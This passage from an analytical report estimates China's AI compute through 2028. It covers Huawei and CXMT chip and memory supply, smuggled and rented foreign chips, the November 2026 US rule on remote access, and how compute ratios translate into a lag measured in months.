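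Even with better engineering, CXMT would have a commercial reason to limit HBM production, because it currently earns more from ordinary memory than it would from HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that its operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, while it sold almost entirely ordinary memory. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel expect this to rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they assume the government will push CXMT to favour HBM. Most forecasts of Chinese AI chip output depend on this shift to HBM.

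Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume and that CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

### What the imported stock allows

Huawei's output in 2025 relied heavily on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, mostly from Samsung. A 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for at most about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and estimates that what remained at the start of 2026 would supply another 280,000 chips. HBM smuggled in 2025 would raise that to 430,000.

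Epoch AI expects the stock to run out during 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year, broken down by memory type, shows how much difference this makes. The last column converts the chip counts to H100 equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and each 950, in either version, as 0.5.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without stacking, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
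| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of this compute. More than two fifths comes from the 950PR, which Huawei built around memory that China can already make in quantity. The chip is designed for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less data movement. It would be poor for training, so the figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents overstates what Huawei adds to China's training capacity.

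The estimate may also be too high for the full year. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

Smuggling could soften the drop after 2026 but would have to be huge to remove it. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply it, Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion.

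### Packaging

The logic dies and the HBM have to sit side by side on a base with very dense wiring. This packaging step is one of China's stronger areas, because companies there have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and much of the equipment falls outside export controls.

Huawei needs that strength because its plans for faster chips depend mostly on packaging. It promises to double performance with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package. Both make failures more likely, and each failed package wastes more good silicon and scarce memory.

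### Ascend chips against Nvidia's

The 910C was Huawei's attempt to approach the H100, and TrendForce (2025) puts it at about 80% of the H100's speed. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it reached only 60% in practice. The comparison below of Huawei's newer chips with Nvidia's gives speed in thousands of trillions of operations a second on 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format used mainly for running models, and bandwidth in terabytes a second. The figures for the 960, 970 and Rubin Ultra are plans or estimates.

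| Chip | Date | Peak speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 4 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | Already shipping | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | 38 | 31 |

Nvidia's lead in speed over Huawei grows from about 7 times to 17.5 times when Rubin arrives. Huawei's Ascend 970 should come close to the speed of a chip Nvidia first shipped in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind at the end of 2028.

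The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller, with the B300 offering twice as much as the 950DT. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. That helps Chinese companies more in running models than in training them, since generating an answer usually depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic.

### Many weak chips in one system

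Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. On paper, the system has the compute of about 307 H100s, compared with 180 for a Blackwell rack of 72 chips. That is 1.7 times the compute from more than five times as many chips.

Later systems are far larger. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100-equivalents, and the Atlas 960 version, due in late 2027, links 15,488. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in a SuperPoD, and data slows down or queues as it travels further. Performance depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system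 performs.

These systems also use more electricity. OpenAI's Abilene site needs about 0.82 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, servers included. To match that, an Ascend 950 and everything around it would have to run on about 0.41 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend chip uses hundreds of watts before counting the extra switches and optical links, so the SuperPoD almost certainly does less computing per unit of power. IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, also identifies power use as the design's weakness.

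China can probably supply the extra power, as it generates plenty of electricity and has few chips to use it on. Even if Huawei's systems needed twice as much power per H100-equivalent as Blackwell, everything Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.5 gigawatts. The bigger constraint is how many systems Huawei can build. McGuire calculated that even with very high chip production, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

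### Software and training runs

Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years less mature, so Huawei's chips are harder to use and run further below their peak speed.

Software matters most in training, where thousands of chips must work together for weeks. DeepSeek made the best-known attempt by a leading Chinese lab to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has trained its own Pangu language models on Ascend chips, but none has been among the Chinese leaders in the comparisons with American models.

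Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to be used for training, but it is unclear how much they have been used to train any frontier model. Alibaba may adopt them fastest. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects its compute shortage to worsen over the next two years, and Hindustan Times reports that the new US restrictions will lead Alibaba to train more of its Qwen models on T-Head chips.

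Epoch AI thinks that CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, could improve quickly if labs keep training on those chips. The labs will find faults in the software, and Chinese labs may tell Huawei more about their models than American labs tell Nvidia. For now, Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

### Estimates of output through 2028

The estimates in the table below are in millions of H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI published its 2026 total for Huawei and its 2028 figure in that unit. The others are converted from chip counts at the rates used above for Huawei's chips. The UBS conversion assumes that the average chip equals 0.37 of an H100 in 2025, which matches the average for ChinaTalk's stock of Chinese chips, and 0.5 in later years.

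| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Huawei, all memory | 0.5–0.6 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Huawei, Chinese HBM only | – | 0.12 | – | 1.0 |
| McGuire, Huawei, median case | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.0 | – |
| McGuire, Huawei, high case | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | – |
| UBS, all Chinese designers | 0.6 | – | 1.9 | 2.8 |

McGuire's chip counts have proved too low. In December 2025, he called 800,000 Huawei chips for that year a very aggressive assumption. It was double the highest public estimate, and the US Commerce Department had cited a figure of 200,000 for all of China. Huawei shipped about 800,000. His conclusion that Huawei would make only a small fraction as much compute as Nvidia still held, because Nvidia's output was also growing fast. For 2026, his median case had Huawei making under 3% as much compute as Nvidia, and his high case about 4%. Epoch AI now estimates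 just under 4%, and 6% at most.

The Epoch AI and UBS estimates for 2028 are closer than they look because they cover different sets of chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets about two thirds of China's HBM. If other designers turned the rest into compute at the same rate, the total from Chinese HBM would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. UBS also counts chips without HBM, such as successors to the 950PR if Huawei makes any. The UBS figure would rise to perhaps 5.5 million if the average Chinese chip in 2028 were as fast as an Ascend 960, but that seems unlikely because many of the chips come from designers whose products are much weaker than Huawei's.

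By 2028, Huawei should trail Nvidia about as much in compute per gigabyte of memory as in memory supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. It expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11 times in 2028 but the gap in compute per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute. More memory alone would no longer be enough to catch up, because each Huawei chip would also have to be much faster. Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's measured by memory bandwidth, compared with about 1% measured by compute.

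### Clusters inside China

Very large training clusters would take a big share of this output. Alibaba's T-Head had sold chips equivalent to about 70,000 H100s by early 2026. A single cluster of all of them would have been about a twentieth the size of Colossus 2. Huawei's Horinger site is somewhat larger, at 7% of Colossus 2's size. ByteDance has built much of its computing capacity abroad, with American chips.

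Huawei's plans are much bigger. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes an Atlas 960 SuperCluster with almost a million chips in 2027. A million Ascend 960s would have about as much computing power as a million H100s, which is nearly all that Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM in 2028. The Ascend 960 is also not due until the end of 2027. Huawei seems very unlikely to build a cluster of that size before 2029 unless it finds a lot of foreign memory and sends nearly all its chips to one customer.

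HK01's *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍* gives a national total of 2,592 exaFLOPS of AI computing, or 2,592 billion billion operations a second, without specifying the precision. That is 1.3 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 8-bit numbers and 2.6 million if it refers to 16-bit numbers. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips physically in China, including foreign ones, amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

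### A high share of a small total

UBS published the most optimistic widely quoted forecast on 24 November 2026. 聯合新聞網's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成* reports that UBS expects Chinese suppliers to ship 3.7 million AI chips in 2027 and 5.5 million in 2028, up from 1.7 million in 2025. Their share of the Chinese market would rise to 83% in 2027 and 88% in 2028. IDC put that share at 41% in 2025 and about 64% in the first half of 2026, according to 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*.

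An 88% share means that 88% of the AI chips sold in China would be Chinese, not that China would have 88% of the compute it wants. The share rises when imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. In 2025, about 4 million AI chips were sold in China, of which 1.65 million were Chinese. Without the other 2.35 million, the domestic share would have been 100%, but China would have had 59% fewer new chips.

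UBS expects China's chip production to grow substantially, but its figures imply that the total Chinese market would grow only 56% from 2025 to 2028, to about 6.25 million chips, because sales of foreign chips would drop to about 750,000. It also expects shipments to fall 20 to 30% short of demand because of limited supplies of HBM and advanced manufacturing capacity.

The pessimists mostly compare China with the United States, not Chinese chips with imported ones. In McGuire's median case, Huawei falls to 1% of Nvidia's compute in 2027. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei below 1% of its American competitors already. However, it counts only 750,000 of the newest chips, which leaves out about half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. UBS's 5.5 million chips, at half an H100 each, would be about 3% of Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia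 in 2028. UBS's forecast for China's market and McGuire's for the compute gap could therefore both be right.

A market share also leaves out compute that never enters China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented access abroad supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. In ChinaTalk's count, which includes both, Chinese-made chips make up only about a third of the total. Chinese chipmakers would have to replace much of that foreign compute before their growing output could narrow the gap with the United States.

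## How much foreign computing do Chinese labs use, and what does the rule of November 2026 cut off?

Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, which is between a fifth and a quarter of their AI compute. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule that could stop most of this renting if officials enforce it. The rule does not cover foreign chips already in China or, as written, data centres in the United States.

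### Legal purchases

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip it had slowed just enough to stay within the limits. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened the limits with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers.

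Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly cut-down models such as the H20. They added less compute than a million H100s would have, since an H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic. The H20's fast memory makes it more useful for running models than for training them.

In January 2026 the US government allowed sales of a much better chip, Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began considering licences for the H200 case by case. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to US customers, and requires Chinese buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

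Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing has in effect blocked them to push companies towards domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Hindustan Times reports that a large number of H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing could let them in if the shortage became bad enough, so this source of foreign compute now depends mainly on the Chinese government.

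### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or around a third of the country's compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide because Epoch AI had only fragmentary evidence. It estimated how many chips leave legitimate supply chains from indictments and press investigations, and how many are resold in China from evidence about vendors and brokers there. It then ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range, and looked at the spread of the totals. A similar earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

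Individual cases show that smuggling on this scale is at least possible. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

Public trade records account for much less than Epoch AI's total. According to Tom's Hardware, the American nonprofit C4ADS traced about $22 million worth of chips through Chinese research institutions and transshipment through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia. It found more going through shell companies, whose owners are hard to identify, so a count of only documented shipments would probably be too low.

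### Renting abroad

Export controls apply to shipments of goods, and a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia never takes delivery of it. BIS could have attached conditions on remote access to its export licences, but as of May 2026 it had not done so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie suggests this may have been deliberate, because rental let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them as customers of American cloud services, and left Washington the option of restricting rental later.

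Data centres therefore grew up just outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor held 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

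ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute that could train a leading model, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. It also cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Chinese labs can't legally buy Blackwells, so they must have rented or smuggled any they used.

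The main estimates of Chinese compute, in millions of H100-equivalents, are these:

| Estimate | Date | All Chinese compute | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | about 2 | – | 0.66 (0.29–1.6) |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | about 1 | – |
| King | May 2026 | – | 0.67–9 | – |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 | 1 | about 0.9 |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | about 6 | 1.2 | – |

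The Institute for Progress figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post. The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute rented through foreign clouds. The 1 million H100-equivalents it counted as rented are 22% of the total, which is consistent with the "nearly a quarter" reported elsewhere. The smuggling figure is a fifth of the same total, based on the institute's estimate of the smuggled share.

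These totals vary by a factor of three, and growth during 2026 explains only part of the difference. ChinaTalk said in April that it would be shocked if its own total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, mainly because of uncertainty about rental and smuggling. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, found that the evidence was consistent with anything from 670,000 to 9 million rented H100-equivalents, though she thought the low end more likely. The estimates of about a million are consistent with her view, but all of them depend on guesses about who the tenants of foreign data centres are.

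### How the rule works

BIS released the rule, called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects public comments until mid-January. This account follows National Law Review (2026) unless another source is named.

BIS has power over chip sales, so the rule works through them. Anyone who exports or resells advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

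TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 334 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips would also exceed the threshold, as would five 72-chip racks.

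A cluster of 758 H100s is small compared with the roughly 2,000 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. If it ran for three months at a third of peak speed, as assumed earlier for the American sites, it would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the estimate for Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run of 2025.

Renting several small clusters would not help a lab train a large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and the limit counts "linked data centres" together, even if only a network connects them. Running a finished model is easier to divide up, because each small cluster can serve its own users. ChinaTalk thinks the threshold is low enough to cover large deployments too, but a company with many small, unconnected rentals might stay below it.

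A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS expects chip sellers to find out who a data centre's clients are, and who owns those clients, by collecting the data centre's own checks on them. If the data centre can't or won't provide the checks, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the Chinese use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

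The rule also covers renting out chips that a data centre already owns. For example, a Malaysian operator that installed 1,000 B200s for local customers would need a licence from BIS to rent them all to a Chinese lab, even though no chips would be shipped. Together the chips have 36 million TPP, three times the limit. Operators that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

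Separately, almost all shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of smuggling through these countries unusually high. About 40 countries already had this requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies that are headquartered in the US or have a US parent are exempt in the five new countries if the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom.

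Chinese companies also have less access to foreign foundries for chips they design themselves. Foundries such as TSMC now have fewer ways to certify that a chip falls outside the controls, and generally need a licence for chips from Chinese designers that BIS has not approved. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

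### An older rule, newly interpreted

BIS also says that much of this rental was never legal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to third countries if they were "for" a company headquartered in China. Many in the industry thought this covered only chips that a Chinese company bought. BIS now says it also covers data-centre capacity if a Chinese company buys it or remotely uses more than half of it. Katten notes that BIS is encouraging companies that may have broken the older rule to report themselves.

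The industry had some reason to be surprised. On 31 May 2026 BIS had issued guidance that its licence requirement applied to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the same guidance told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS has given operators who want to keep doing business with American suppliers a strong reason to drop large Chinese tenants now, whatever a court would eventually decide about 2023.

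### What the rule leaves open

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips installed there have never been exported, and Carnegie says BIS has no authority over domestic sales to American companies, even those with foreign parent companies. As the rule is written, a Chinese lab could rent a large cluster in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this, but a clarification may not be enough if BIS lacks the legal authority to restrict such rentals.

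The rule exempts compute that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show people. The company can't use that compute to generate text, images or code. The exemption could still be important, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It would be hard for an outsider to check whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a language model. Katten found that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it states that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

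Licensing decisions could matter more than either gap. BIS will judge applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't list the factors BIS will consider. Its handling of ByteDance and Alibaba may indicate how it will decide. The two companies applied for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without action. The chips would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented computing.

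It is also unclear how strictly BIS will enforce the rule, because other agencies wrote it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council were the authors. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rule came out days after the Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

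There are some reasons to expect serious enforcement. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements (The Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Most of the known Chinese rental is also in a few very large buildings, which are much easier to police than smuggling.

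### How much compute China could lose

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. It expected 2.8 million of the 8.8 million to be rented, nearly three times as much as in 2026. If the rule stopped all rental and nothing else changed, China would have about 6 million at the end of 2027, a third less than forecast but 30% more than now.

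The loss would be larger at first. If existing rentals ended in February, labs would lose compute equal to about a third of China's frontier training capacity, by ChinaTalk's estimate, before domestic chips could replace it. Smugglers might bring into China some of the chips that would have gone to Johor, which would reduce the loss.

ChinaTalk modelled the rule's effect as a delay in compute. If China reaches in June an amount of compute it would have reached in March without the rule, the delay is three months. Counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, ChinaTalk found that for every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule cuts off, the delay by the end of 2028 is slightly more than a month. The six months in the article's title therefore corresponds to cutting off about half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the effect on the models to be smaller.

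### Reported delays

The clearest reports of damage come from unnamed Reuters sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and did not. One source said the new restrictions could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which has released a major model about every six months, expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The source estimated that Moonshot would release its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027.

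The rule can't be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because it took effect on 19 November and lets existing rentals continue for 90 days. The sources also blamed American labs' safeguards against distillation for delays at both Z.ai and Moonshot. Both companies depend on investors, and may find a US rule easier to explain to them than trouble with a training run. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November and said it matched models three or four times its size. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 matters less.

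Moonshot's estimate is more informative, though it is a worst-case forecast. The company rents the compute it trains on, prefers overseas providers, and according to the source couldn't make up the difference inside China. Moonshot has already lost some supply. The Information reported that the company had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre.

Suppliers are also pulling back. A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where most shipments now need a licence. In early November, before the rule existed, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow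 and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive has also warned of a growing compute shortage.

### Stockpiles and small labs

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can absorb a loss of rented compute better than the start-ups can. Hindustan Times reports that all three are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones. They also earn money from shopping, games and advertising, so a delayed model does not threaten their survival.

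DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have no such cushion. They lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise more, and some investors worry that the labs' engineers will leave for places with more chips. This matters for the gap with the United States because small labs have recently built many of the best Chinese models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Alibaba has sometimes matched them, though, and could take the lead if they stall.

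Moonshot is now looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. But the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies everywhere outside the United States, so moving from Malaysia to Europe or Japan gives a Chinese lab no legal advantage unless BIS grants a licence, though it might help a lab hide who is renting.

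The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access, which might let BIS restrict rentals of computing inside the United States as well. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, tracking AI chips after export, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on chipmaking tools.

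## How does a lead in compute become a lead in months?

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally good methods can build roughly what the rival could build when it had that much compute, so the lag is the time since then. Because the leading labs' resources have grown so fast, even a very large shortage of chips may leave a follower only months behind.

### The formula

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on its effective compute, which is compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that American effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and that China has the same methods but R times less compute. China is then where the United States was L years earlier, with

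g^L = R, so L = ln R / ln g.

If US labs increase their compute 5 times a year and their methods become 3 times more efficient each year, g is 5 × 3 = 15. A tenfold compute ratio then gives a lead of ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, and a thirtyfold ratio gives about 15 months. Each further tripling adds about 5 months, so even a large lead in compute becomes a fairly modest lead in time.

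The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. This table shows the lag in months for different rates of compute growth, with efficiency gains held at 3x a year.

| Compute growth a year | g | Lag at a ratio of 5 | Lag at a ratio of 10 | Lag at a ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 15 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| 4x | 12 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 2.5x | 7.5 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 2x | 6 | 11 | 15 | 23 |

If the ratio of US to Chinese compute stays constant, so does China's lag in months, however many gigawatts the United States adds. If both countries triple their compute every year, for example, the absolute difference in compute also triples, but the lag doesn't change. The lag grows only if the ratio grows or overall progress slows. Slower progress lengthens it because China needs more time to make up the same difference in capability.

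Under the formula, the lag is one year when R equals g. For a gap that wide, the United States would need 15 times China's compute at g = 15, but only six times at g = 6.

If Chinese compute grows more slowly than American compute, China will take longer to match today's best US model than the formula suggests, because the wait depends on how fast Chinese compute grows. With a tenfold US lead and Chinese effective compute growing 6x a year, the wait is 15 months, even if American effective compute is growing 15x a year.

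### How fast is effective compute growing?

The largest training runs have grown about 5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010. OpenAI's total compute, which includes the chips that serve its users, grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

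The whole industry is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Together they used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

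After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that 4x growth would then require the industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. So the slower rows of the table are realistic, though perhaps not until after 2028.

The 3x growth in efficiency is the weaker assumption. If compute still grows 5x a year, a tenfold ratio would give a lead of 12 months with 2x efficiency growth and about 9 months with 5x.

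### The ratio between the two countries

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute vary widely, mostly because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about 3. The compute ratio is higher because the average chip in the United States is more powerful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the United States 75% and China 15% of the performance of the clusters in its dataset, a ratio of 5. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio between 9 and 12.

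The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives a much higher ratio, between 21 and 49, but that ratio covers only compute produced in 2026 and assumes that no chips are exported or smuggled to China. Older chips keep working for years, so a high ratio in new production raises the ratio of total compute only gradually.

The United States would have about 6 to 8 times as much AI compute as China at the end of 2026 if recent growth continues. By Epoch AI's totals, the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and capacity had grown about 2.6x in a year. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the total to roughly 52 million. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States, and the same share of the 2026 total would be about 37 million. Estimates of Chinese compute from this autumn, including rentals abroad,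 run from 4.6 to 6 million.

The ratio for 2028 is much more of a guess. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, imply that output doubles each year. If all AI chip sales doubled too, the United States would have about 175 million by the end of 2028. China might have 7.5 to 12 million. This adds 1.5 to 3 million from Chinese factories in 2028 to the 6 to 8.8 million forecast for the end of 2027, a range that depends on what happens to rentals. The ratio would then be about 15 to 23.

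This calculation probably overstates the US lead. Selling 128 million H100-equivalents in 2028 would require about 50 gigawatts of new computing capacity worldwide that year, and American sites are already behind schedule. If sales grew by half each year instead, the ratio would be between 10 and 17. Washington could also lower the ratio by allowing more chip sales to China. McGuire calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

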